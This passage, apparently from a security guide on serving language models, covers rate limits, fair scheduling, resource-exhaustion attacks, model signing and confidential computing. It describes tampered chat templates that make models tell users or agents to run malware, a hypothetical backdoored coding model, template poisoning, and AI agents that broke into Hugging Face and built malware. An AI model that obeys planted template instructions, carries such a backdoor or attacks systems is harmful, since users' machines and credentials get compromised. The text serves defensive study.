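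Attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in 2026. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that two endpoints for testing tool servers ran any command a caller supplied. LiteLLM required a valid key but did not check that the caller was an administrator. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then found that a separate flaw in LiteLLM's web framework could remove the need for a key.

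TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes two more LiteLLM flaws, both found by Check Point Research. The first let users with minimal rights overwrite the administrator's login. The second let them send the gateway's requests, including the provider's key, to a server of their choice. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9, but an operator who suspects a break-in also has to replace every key that the gateway held.

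### Correctly identified users

A paying customer with a legitimate account can still send ThinkTrap's short prompts or carry out Fill and Squeeze. Authentication lets the operator trace the requests and close the account, but only after the operator notices the damage.

Closing accounts deters attackers less on a free tier, where they can open another with a new e-mail address. Requiring a phone number or payment card makes new accounts harder to open, but it also turns away some genuine users.

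A valid key also does not show that its owner wanted the work done. If a web page containing malicious instructions has misled a customer's agent, closing the account would punish the victim.

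## Limits on how much each user can consume

Once a server knows which customer sent a request, it can count what that customer uses and refuse anything over a limit. Most services apply several limits. They first check a new request against limits on requests and tokens per minute, then against limits on how many of the customer's requests can run or wait at once. They cap the length and time of a response while the model writes it, and they also limit the customer's total spending each month.

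### Requests per minute and tokens per minute

The simplest limit is on the number of requests, but the amount of work per request can vary widely. Ten 30-token answers to customers' questions total 300 tokens, while ten replies that each reach 32,768 tokens, the cap on Li and colleagues' smaller server, total 327,680. Some commercial caps are higher. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for that model, released in September 2026, so ten replies could total 1.28 million. At the model's price of $50 per million output tokens, ten 30-token answers cost 1.5 cents and ten replies of the maximum length cost $64.

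Providers therefore limit tokens as well. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives each customer organization separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each class of model. The limits depend on the organization's tier, which Anthropic assigns by usage history and account standing. For Claude Fable 5.2, the standard limits in late November 2026 were:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap, all models |
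|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

A Start customer who used all 4,000 requests would have only 25 output tokens per request, so most customers will reach the token limit long before the request limit. OpenAI sets similar limits as well as daily ones, and the first limit a customer reaches applies.

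Anthropic's token limits leave out input read from the cache of earlier requests, which matters for agents because they resend the whole conversation at every turn. In the earlier example of an agent that makes a hundred calls, the model processes 5.15 million input tokens, but only about 101,000 are new. If the cache supplies all the rest, only the new tokens count toward the input limit. The customer still pays for the cached tokens, at $0.20 per million according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, or about a dollar in this case.

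### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces these rates with the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers used long before language models. The "tokens" in its name are permits and not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. Each customer has a bucket that refills steadily up to a maximum:

credits now = min(capacity, credits at last check + refill rate × seconds since last check)

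If the bucket holds the credits a request needs, the server subtracts them and lets the request through. Otherwise it returns an error, often with the number of seconds to wait.

Suppose the limit is 60 requests per minute, with a capacity of 60 credits and a refill rate of one per second. A customer who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one per second, for a total of 120 in the first minute. Over any period of t seconds, the most a customer can use is

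maximum use = capacity + refill rate × t

A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. This protects the server better but could reject requests from a program that sends five together and then none for a minute.

Output tokens complicate the calculation because the server doesn't know a reply's length in advance. It could reserve credits for the longest reply the request allows and return the unused ones. But with a bucket of 100,000 credits, a request that allowed 128,000 output tokens could never start, even if its answer would have been one word. Anthropic instead counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the maximum the customer set. This is fairer to ordinary users, but it lets many long requests start before any of them has used many credits.

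### Running and waiting requests

A concurrency limit covers that gap by restricting how many of a customer's requests can run at once. The number in progress follows from their rate and duration:

average number in progress = requests per second × average duration in seconds

At 50 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes 15 seconds, so a customer who sends ten such requests per minute has an average of 2.5 in progress. If every reply ran to 32,768 tokens, the average would be about 270. A limit of four concurrent requests would prevent the customer from exceeding that number in either case.

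The right limit on simultaneous requests depends on how much memory each one can use. On a 48 GB card running Qwen3-8B, four requests of the maximum length fill the KV cache, so a limit of four per customer still lets one customer fill it.

Requests above the concurrency limit have to wait or fail. If the queue has no maximum length, it grows for as long as requests arrive faster than the server finishes them, and each new request waits longer than the last. A maximum length lets the server refuse new requests immediately, so clients can try another service. But if all customers share one queue limit, an attacker can fill the queue and everyone else gets errors. Each customer therefore needs a separate limit on waiting requests.

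Anthropic and OpenAI both publish queue limits for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk for later processing. Anthropic allows a Start customer 200,000 waiting batch requests. OpenAI limits the input tokens waiting for each model, which is a better measure of the pending work than the number of requests, although it doesn't account for the length of the replies.

Clients that are refused for exceeding a limit often retry immediately, which adds to the load. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, unsuccessful requests count towards the per-minute limits, so a program that keeps resending a request can keep itself locked out for longer.

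### Limits on length and time

OpenAI's output cap includes hidden reasoning, so a customer who sets the cap too low may pay for reasoning and get no answer. A separate limit on reasoning would leave part of the cap for the answer.

An output cap protects a server only if the server can handle replies of that length at the rate they arrive. Li and colleagues found that a cap of 1,024 tokens, which they considered reasonable, left their smaller server almost as slow under ThinkTrap as no cap at all. That server was unusually weak, so the result does not show that the same cap would fail elsewhere. An operator can check whether a cap is low enough by multiplying it by the number of requests customers may send per minute and comparing the result with the server's measured speed in tokens per minute.

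A timeout limits the time a request can take, whatever its length. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 60-second timeout allows about 1,200 tokens. If Fill and Squeeze slows the server to 194 milliseconds per token, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the same timeout allows only about 300. A 500-token answer that normally takes 25 seconds would then fail, and the user would probably send the question again. Excluding time spent in the queue from the timeout would prevent some of these failures, but the slower decoding would still count toward the limit.

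### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the total damage when an attacker stays within every other limit. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a thief who used a Start account's full allowance of the model would spend $4 per minute on input and $4 on output. The $500 cap would stop the theft after about an hour, or sooner if the thief also used other models, which have their own rate limits. On a Scale account, the thief could spend $64 per minute on the same model and continue for more than two days before reaching the $200,000 cap.

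When an organization reaches its tier's spending cap, Anthropic pauses its access until the first day of the next month unless the organization obtains a higher limit. An attacker who can make an application spend money can therefore take it offline by using up its budget. The cap turns a denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the owner's bill, into a denial-of-service attack, which is usually better for the owner but not for the application's users.

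Customers can also set lower limits for the whole organization or for individual workspaces, and can raise these without asking Anthropic. A company that gives each application its own workspace and limit can contain most of the damage, because a compromised chatbot would use up only its own budget and the company's other applications would keep running.

### Fair shares and the Virtual Token Counter

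Fixed limits can waste capacity. A customer limited to ten requests per minute has to wait after the tenth even if the server is otherwise idle, and at a busy time a hundred customers within their limits can still overload it. A fair scheduler instead divides the available capacity among the customers who want it. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea from computer networks in its Virtual Token Counter (VTC) algorithm.

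The scheduler keeps a counter for each customer. When it admits a request from customer k, it adds the cost of the prompt:

counter of k ← counter of k + w_p × input tokens

After each decode step, it charges every customer i for the tokens just produced:

counter of i ← counter of i + w_q × number of i's requests in the batch

The weights w_p and w_q set how heavily input and output count toward a user's consumption. Sheng and colleagues used 1 and 2, following OpenAI's prices. Because the scheduler counts output as it is generated, it doesn't need to predict the length of a reply.

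When the batch has room, the scheduler admits the oldest request from whichever waiting customer has the lowest counter. Suppose customer A's counter is at 5,000, customer B's is at 4,000, and each of B's prompts has 600 tokens. B's first request raises B's counter to 4,600, which is still below A's, so B goes again. That raises B's counter to 5,200, and A goes next.

A customer who has been away would have a very low counter and could take over the server until the counter caught up. To prevent this, VTC raises a returning customer's counter to at least the lowest counter among those already waiting. In tests without this step, a customer who returned after a quiet period received much more than an equal share.

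Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. For any two customers f and g who both have requests waiting throughout a period,

|service to f − service to g| ≤ 2 × max(w_p × longest prompt, w_q × M)

where service is the weighted number of tokens and M is the largest number of tokens the running batch can hold. The proof relies on the fact that the scheduler always serves the lowest counter next, which keeps the counters of waiting customers within max(w_p × longest prompt, w_q × M) of each other. A waiting customer's counter rises by exactly the service it receives. The difference in service over a period therefore cannot exceed the gap between the counters at the start plus the gap at the end, which gives the factor of 2.

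The limit on the difference in service between users doesn't grow with the length of the period, but it can be large. With a cache of 180,000 tokens and an output weight of 2, it is 720,000 units, or 360,000 output tokens, which a server writing 500 tokens per second takes 12 minutes to produce. VTC therefore guarantees roughly equal service over a day but not over a few minutes. Sheng and colleagues proved that no scheduler that fills all available memory and never preempts requests can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

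In a test on ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, VTC processed 779 tokens per second. Each of the site's 27 models counted as a customer, and all the requests went to one small model on a single GPU. Limiting each customer to 5 requests per minute cut throughput to 340 tokens per second. A limit of 30 allowed 747 but gave little protection from the heaviest users. In another test of VTC, one customer sent 30 requests per minute, and its response time stayed about the same while a second customer increased its rate until the server was overloaded.

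These tests included no requests designed to exploit the scheduler, and no reply in the recorded traffic was longer than 977 tokens. VTC never preempts a running request, so a customer who fills the cache during a quiet moment keeps that memory until the replies end. It also stops admitting requests if the next one does not fit, which can delay shorter requests behind it.

*Equinox* (2025) objects more broadly that equal token counts do not mean equal treatment for users or equal use of the hardware. It proposes two counters per customer, one for user treatment and one for hardware use, and sets them from predictions before a request runs.

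#### Many accounts, one attacker

VTC shares capacity equally among accounts, so an attacker gains by opening more of them. If an attacker has k busy accounts and there are m other busy customers, then over a long period

attacker's share = k / (k + m)

If accounts share the service equally, an attacker competing with ten busy customers gets 9% of it with one account, 50% with ten accounts and 90% with 90. The longest time a new customer may have to wait also rises with the number of accounts.

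Wang and colleagues likewise argue that operators should apply limits on request rates and concurrency to the person or company behind the accounts, identified, for example, through payment details. Anthropic sets its limits per organization, and it may start new organizations on lower limits until they build up some history. A patient attacker could still build up several organizations, but this takes time and money.

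### Memory quotas

Fill and Squeeze works by filling the KV cache. Request limits and VTC don't directly limit how much of the cache one customer holds, but a memory quota does. Wang and colleagues argue that no single customer can fill the cache if each customer's quota is well below the cache's capacity.

On the card with room for 180,000 tokens, a quota of a quarter of the cache would be 45,000 tokens. This allows one Qwen3-8B request of the maximum length, 40,960 tokens, or 45 conversations of a thousand tokens each. An attacker would need four accounts instead of one to fill the cache, so the quota also has to apply to the person or company behind the accounts. Ordinary traffic also takes up part of the cache, so fewer accounts might be enough at a busy time.

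Quotas leave memory unused when few customers are active. In this example, a single customer with a large job could use only a quarter of an otherwise idle cache. Sheng and colleagues note that such limits would tighten VTC's guarantee but would also leave memory unused. An operator could lend out spare memory and preempt the borrower's requests when others need it, but the server would have to recompute the preempted work, and Fill and Squeeze exploits this recomputation.

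Wang and colleagues did not test quotas. They also suggest sending streamed text in larger chunks, because the attacker uses the time between tokens to estimate how full the cache is. Without that signal, the attacker would have to send Fill and Squeeze requests blindly, which would make the attack less efficient.

### Detectors and adaptive limits

Another approach is to identify abusive requests and restrict only those. Li and colleagues tried to stop ThinkTrap with a detector that looked for repeated four-token sequences. The server failed after only a few dozen hostile prompts, and checking every reply reduced throughput from the start of the test.

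Li and colleagues' other defence, which processes requests in turns of at most 1,024 tokens, did keep the server running. They describe it as following VTC, but they added the ability to interrupt a running request. A 10,000-token solution to a maths problem needs ten turns, and at a busy time it waits behind other requests before each turn.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F* (a different team from the one that studied agents' growing bills), combined a detector with limits that adapt to each user. In the first stage, the system measures each finished request's running time, peak memory, peak GPU use, and input and output lengths. From these it calculates two scores. One compares the amount of computing resources with the average for ordinary requests:

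consumption index = length of (time, GPU use, output tokens) for this request / length of the same vector for the average ordinary request

PD3F gives each request two scores. One is a "length", the square root of the sum of the squares of the request's time, memory, input and output. The other measures how closely the pattern of those four quantities resembles an ordinary request. PD3F compares both scores with the range found in past harmless traffic.

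Users' reputation scores determine who goes next. A user's reputation rises after a request whose two scores are both normal, falls slightly if one is abnormal, and falls sharply if both are. Users who have not had a turn for a long time gradually regain their reputation.

The second stage shortens replies. PD3F sets a soft limit for each user:

soft limit = lowest limit + (reputation / starting reputation) × (server's maximum − lowest limit)

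PD3F's lowest limit is twice the average length of ordinary replies. If ordinary replies average 300 tokens and the server's maximum is 4,096, a user with half the starting reputation has a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Beyond that limit, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token increasingly likely, so the model should finish its answer instead of stopping in the middle of a word.

The researchers simulated ten ordinary users and two attackers on six open models, with three kinds of attack. In most tests, PD3F completed more than four times as many ordinary requests per second as a server that handled requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as one that gave users equal turns. Both stages of PD3F contributed to the improvement. Under one attack on Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary users completed 0.26 requests per second, compared with 0.09 when equal turns replaced the reputation scores.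 Without the soft limit, the whole test took 67,943 seconds instead of 18,758.

PD3F would probably achieve smaller gains on a normal server, because Zhang and colleagues ran only one request at a time. In that setup, one long reply blocks every other request. Continuous batching prevents this when the server has spare memory.

#### False alarms and long answers

PD3F's published "false prediction rate" averaged about 1% and reached 6.6% on Mistral-7B. This is the share of flagged requests that were harmless, whereas a false positive rate is usually the share of harmless requests that were flagged. The two rates can be very different when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks, it flags 10 attacks and about 100 harmless requests, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false.

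The harmless requests in the test were mostly school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, so they show little about how PD3F would treat someone who needs a long report or a difficult proof. If the consumption index uses raw units, output length will usually dominate it, because a long reply has thousands of tokens while GPU use is at most 100%. Long legitimate answers would then look suspicious, and users who often need them could lose reputation.

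PD3F had mixed effects when there was no attack. On Llama-3.1-70B, throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second, while four of the other five models became faster. In a check of three models on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, average accuracy rose on one and fell by four percentage points on the other two. These changes are within the variation expected from such small samples.

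An attacker can also get around the scores. PD3F can judge a request only after it finishes, and a new user begins with the full starting reputation, so each new account gets at least one long reply before any penalty. An account's reputation also recovers while it sends no requests.

Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler measure, each user's ratio of output to input tokens, and suggest slowing down users who repeatedly trigger the longest replies. They have not tested this proposal. A 20-token prompt that produces 4,096 tokens has a ratio of about 205 whether it is an attack or an ordinary request for a long story, so the operator would need to look at a user's pattern over many requests.

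Checking prompts avoids these problems but catches fewer attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary prompts scored 14.6 and prompts from a gradient search scored 5,104, so a filter for high perplexity would easily catch the gradient-search prompts. It would miss prompts from AutoDoS, an attack that writes fluent text, because they scored only 3.4, lower than ordinary prompts.

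### The evidence for OWASP's recommendations

OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption recommends many measures. Researchers have attacked language models to test some of the measures that address overload.

| Recommendation | Tested against an attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Yes | Li and colleagues overloaded their servers with only ten requests per minute |
| Managing resources for each user | Yes | Turns of 1,024 tokens stopped one attacker, and PD3F reduced the damage from two |
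| Detecting unusual use | Yes | Repetition and perplexity checks missed fluent attacks, while PD3F caught nearly all the attacks in its own tests |
| Adding capacity | Yes | Wang and colleagues found that eight GPUs withstood an attack of fixed strength |
| Checking inputs | Partly | Limits on fields stop known crashes, but ThinkTrap's prompts are valid |
| Hiding token probabilities | Indirectly | ThinkTrap does not use them |
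| Training models to resist attacks | Not on large chat models | Wang and colleagues consider it too expensive for models with 70 billion parameters or more |
| Timeouts, queue limits and reduced service under load | Not in these studies | General practice from other web services |

Rate limits were more effective than the first row suggests, because Li and colleagues deliberately stayed within the limit. To do so, they had to search for prompts that produce very long replies, which a limit on output tokens per minute would also have restricted. None of these studies tested token limits like those Anthropic and OpenAI now publish, either against a single account or against an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts.

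## Signing and checking weight files before they are loaded

Logins and usage limits control who can use a model and how much, but they don't protect against someone replacing or editing the model's files before the serving engine loads them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and obtained several service credentials. OODA Loop (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. Operators could take the company's word for this, or they could use model signing, which lets them compare their files with a record the publisher has signed.

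### Altered weights, hidden code and changed templates

Altered weights are hard to recognise because nobody can tell what billions of numbers mean by reading them. FragToken, the attack that makes a model write the same text in more tokens, works entirely through the weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tampered with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to measure how much a statistical check would miss. The check had to tolerate the small differences that arise when different computers compress the same model. Within that tolerance, an attacker could shift up to about 0.2% of the weights, some 3 million, by one step each. A targeted edit to the embeddings also went undetected.

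Both attacks are research demonstrations. Recent criminal attacks on Hugging Face users relied on code and templates, which probably take less skill.

Some weight files can run code when a program opens them. Pickle, the Python format behind the LMCache flaw, stores instructions for rebuilding data, and an instruction can call any function on the machine. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only plain numbers and a short header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The loader copies the numbers without running any instructions from the file.

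A model's repository can still contain Python files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November. Its configuration file named the attacker's Python files as the code that defines the model. Anyone who loaded the model with custom code enabled ran a credential-stealing program before the loader had read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

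Refusing custom code does not always stop a malicious repository from running code on a machine that loads it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Diffusers, a library mainly for image-generating models, each of which could allow this.

Attackers can also leave the weights alone and change the files that accompany them, such as the chat template. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two, from an account called Mir2k, used GGUF, a format for llama.cpp and Ollama that can hold the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. Mir2k had added an 11.47 MB Windows program after the weights, in a part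 of the file that llama.cpp does not read, so the model ran normally.

The altered template instructed the model to start every reply with a command for the user's computer. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a user who ran the command extracted the hidden program and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command. The other three repositories targeted agents that can run commands, and their templates contained instructions to download and run a script.

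Mir2k changed the template in an update on 26 November, after people had begun downloading the models, according to 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. An operator who had pinned an earlier version would not have received that update. Switching to safetensors would not have helped, because models in that format keep their templates in separate files that an attacker can change just as easily.

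A more elaborate attack splits the hostile logic between two files so that neither looks suspicious alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, hid a marker in a wrapper (the program that formats prompts and replies) and put a matching keyed hash in a configuration file. The wrapper altered the model's replies only when the two matched. The attack left the weights unchanged, so a signature on the weights alone would not reveal it. It requires a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, so it is harder to carry out than Mir2k's.

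### Following a one-byte change

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but changing "dog" to "cog" makes it begin e4c4d8f3. Finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error.

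To sign a model, the publisher hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and uses a private key to compute a signature over the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The publisher can also record the signature in a public log. Before loading the model, the operator checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

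Suppose an attacker edits one weight in a copy of Qwen3-8B. The model stores each weight in two bytes, and changing one byte from 3C to BC (in hexadecimal) can turn a weight of 0.02 into −0.02. The files still total 16.4 GB, and the model would probably answer almost as before. The attacker can then try to cover up the change:

| What the attacker does | What the operator's check finds |
|---|---|
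| Changes the byte | The file's hash differs from the one in the manifest |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | The signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the expected publisher |
| Signs it with the publisher's stolen identity | Every check succeeds, but the public log contains a signature that the publisher did not make |

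The operator therefore has to know in advance who should have signed the model. Mir2k registered the names of popular models before they were released, and it could have signed its files under its own account. A check that accepted any valid signature would have approved them.

Hashing takes time because the computer must read every byte. At 2 GB per second, Qwen3-8B takes about 8 seconds and a 1 TB model takes more than 8 minutes. A program can hash several files, or several parts of one file, at the same time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU and arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two below it. If one of 1,024 parts changed, the program would recompute only that part's hash and the ten above it.

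### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports the main open standard for signing models. Its working group released version 1.0 of a signing program, model-signing, on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a single signature file that sits beside the model and covers its weights, configuration and tokenizer. Publishers don't have to change or repackage the model.

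*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the reasons for signing a single manifest instead of each file. If a publisher signed each file separately, files from different versions could be mixed and each would still have a valid signature. A single manifest fixes which files belong together. It also lets an operator who downloads only part of a repository check just those files. Before signing, the program puts the manifest into a standard form so that the same files always give the same bytes to sign.

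Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key, but they then have to protect it for years. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, removes that task by using an account the publisher already has:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The signing program creates a temporary key pair.
3. A Sigstore service issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account.
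4. The program signs the manifest and records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
5. The program saves the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in one file.

A stolen temporary key is useless once the certificate expires. The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so operators can still check the signature years later. Google recommends Sigstore as the default method because most developers don't want to manage keys.

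A signing log helps detect a stolen identity only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch for signatures made under their own names. If an operator loads a falsely signed model an hour after its release, the publisher probably won't have noticed the false signature yet.

### Who checks signatures in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then check the signature themselves. All three come from NVIDIA's own service, so an attacker who controlled it could replace them together. An operator can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and comparing later copies with it.

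Google's team tried a more automatic method with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the site signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity, checks the signature and displays the result, so uploaders don't need to do anything new. But a signature made at upload shows only which account sent the files. If someone has stolen the account or altered the model before the upload, the site will still sign the files.

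Some other companies still treat signing as a trial feature. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list AI model signing and verification as a Technology Preview in version 1.3.2 of its signing product.

Operators can check signatures with any serving engine by running the verification program first and starting the engine only if the check passes. For models on Kubernetes, Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* points to a Model Validation Operator, which performs these checks.

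CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading, because an attacker with access to the disk could change the files in between. The second check still leaves a short gap if the engine reads the files again afterwards, so it is safest to copy them to storage that nobody else can write to, verify the copy and load from there.

The check should also cover every file that affects the model's answers. By default, the model-signing program skips files related to the Git version-control system, and operators can exclude other files. An operator who excluded the chat template to avoid an error message would have no protection against a change like Mir2k's.

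### Quantized copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store most weights in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the original publisher often makes these copies, and the publisher's signature does not cover them because their bytes are different. Whoever makes a copy can sign it, but a dishonest person can also sign an altered copy. To check that a copy is faithful, a recipient has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes.

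Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see how often the conversion to GGUF could be repeated. Of the 198 that contained weight files, none recorded everything needed. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, and the missing information was mostly about the software. Only 19 model pages named the release of llama.cpp used for the conversion, and none gave the compiler's settings for arithmetic.

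Those settings matter because some processors multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once, while others round after each step. Liu and Tsai ran the same conversion on two types of processor and got different files in three of four formats. When they turned off the combined operation, the two processors produced identical files in all four formats. This had almost no effect on quality in the one case they measured, where the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 10.744 to 10.750.

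They also tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce only one. When they added the arithmetic setting and the number format that the converter had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven exactly. One converter had made all eight files and had also published the full-precision weights and calibration data, so copies from other sources may be harder to reproduce. Still, converters could make many copies checkable by publishing a few more details.

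### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed them. If the operator has checked the signer's identity, this rules out later changes by a website, a thief or a colleague with access to the disk. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, but this is true only for recipients who verify the signature and know who should have signed the model.

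The signature does not prove that the publisher is honest. Suppose a publisher trains a coding model to add a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain company, and to write sound code otherwise. The publisher then hashes the files, signs the manifest and logs the signature. Every operator's check succeeds, because nobody has changed the files since. Repeating a quantized conversion would not help either, because it would reproduce the flaw. An operator would have to find the flaw by testing the model, and ordinary tests would miss it unless a prompt happened to mention the company. The contractor in the FragToken scenario could sign the altered model in the same way.

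Signing still makes it easier to hold such a publisher responsible. CoSAI's approach is to treat each signature as a claim by an identified party and to stop trusting that party if the claim proves false. This deters established companies more than it deters someone who can open a new account.

An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign bad weights. Google's account of how signing protects users assumes that nobody has compromised the machines that trained the model. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. If the two manifests differ, the publisher should be able to explain why.

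Publishers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims about the files, provenance claims about how the publisher made the model, and claims about the model's properties, such as a test score. It envisages organisations first signing files, then linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally using automatic rules to reject models without the required claims. A signed test score proves that the publisher reported the score, but someone would have to repeat the test to confirm that the score is correct.

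The check applies only to the weight files, so it cannot detect bit flips in accelerator memory or new weights sent through vLLM's update_weights path.

### Signature schemes and the December 2026 statement

Signing and checking weight files depends on the mathematics behind the hashes and signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

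Sigstore mostly uses ECDSA signatures on the P-256 elliptic curve with SHA-256. The model-signing program also accepts keys on the larger P-384 and P-521 curves. The joint statement does not specify whether the weaknesses affect any of these, so this is not publicly known.

If ECDSA turned out to be breakable, an attacker might be able to sign an altered model in the publisher's name. Sigstore's certificates and log might not expose the forgery, because they mostly rely on ECDSA too.

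Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes the security company's two years of work to let Sigstore users choose among approved combinations of signature scheme and hash function. The operator's settings determine which combinations are acceptable. Letting the signed data determine this is dangerous, and some web login libraries once accepted forged tokens that were marked as needing no signature.

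Trail of Bits implemented ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Sigstore (2025) added ML-DSA to its format so people could experiment with it, but planned to wait for well-tested code before using it in the public service. An ML-DSA signature takes up kilobytes, compared with tens of bytes for an elliptic-curve signature, but the difference hardly matters for a model of several gigabytes.

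During the changeover, a model may carry both an old and a new signature. An attacker who could forge the old kind might then delete the new one, and the attack would work if the operator's program accepted the old signature alone. Operators can prevent this by requiring the new signature on models from every publisher that has started to use it.

Operators can also keep a list of hashes for models they have already verified, stored where the serving machines cannot change it. A later check against that list needs no signature, though it still relies on SHA-256.

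## Encrypting weights and releasing the key only to verified machines

Once the weights and the code that uses them are in memory, signing does not stop the host's administrators, or anyone who breaks into an administrator's account, from reading or changing them.

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they reach a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A remote key server releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved which software is running inside the TEE.

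The main public design comes from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The design involves three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the users who send prompts, and the provider whose machines run the model. It assumes an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

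### From encrypted file to running model

On current servers, a TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory and block access by the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. Intel's older SGX protects a single program in a similar way.

A model starts in these steps:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. A second key, which stays on the key server, encrypts the data key.
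2. The parties agree on a loader, a program that decrypts and runs models, and record the hashes of the approved version.
3. The provider starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware hashes each piece of software as it boots. These hashes are the boot measurements.
4. The loader creates a temporary key pair and obtains signed reports from the processor and the accelerator. The processor's report includes the measurements and the temporary public key.
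5. The key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the approved list.
6. If they match, the key server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader.
7. The loader decrypts the weights inside protected memory and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

Steps 4 and 5 are attestation. The hardware builds up a measurement one component at a time:

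new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of next component)

If the provider changes one byte of the operating system, its measurement and every later one in the chain change, and the key server does not release the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes in which a separate attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values. That service can pass the evidence on to checking services that Intel and NVIDIA run for their own chips.

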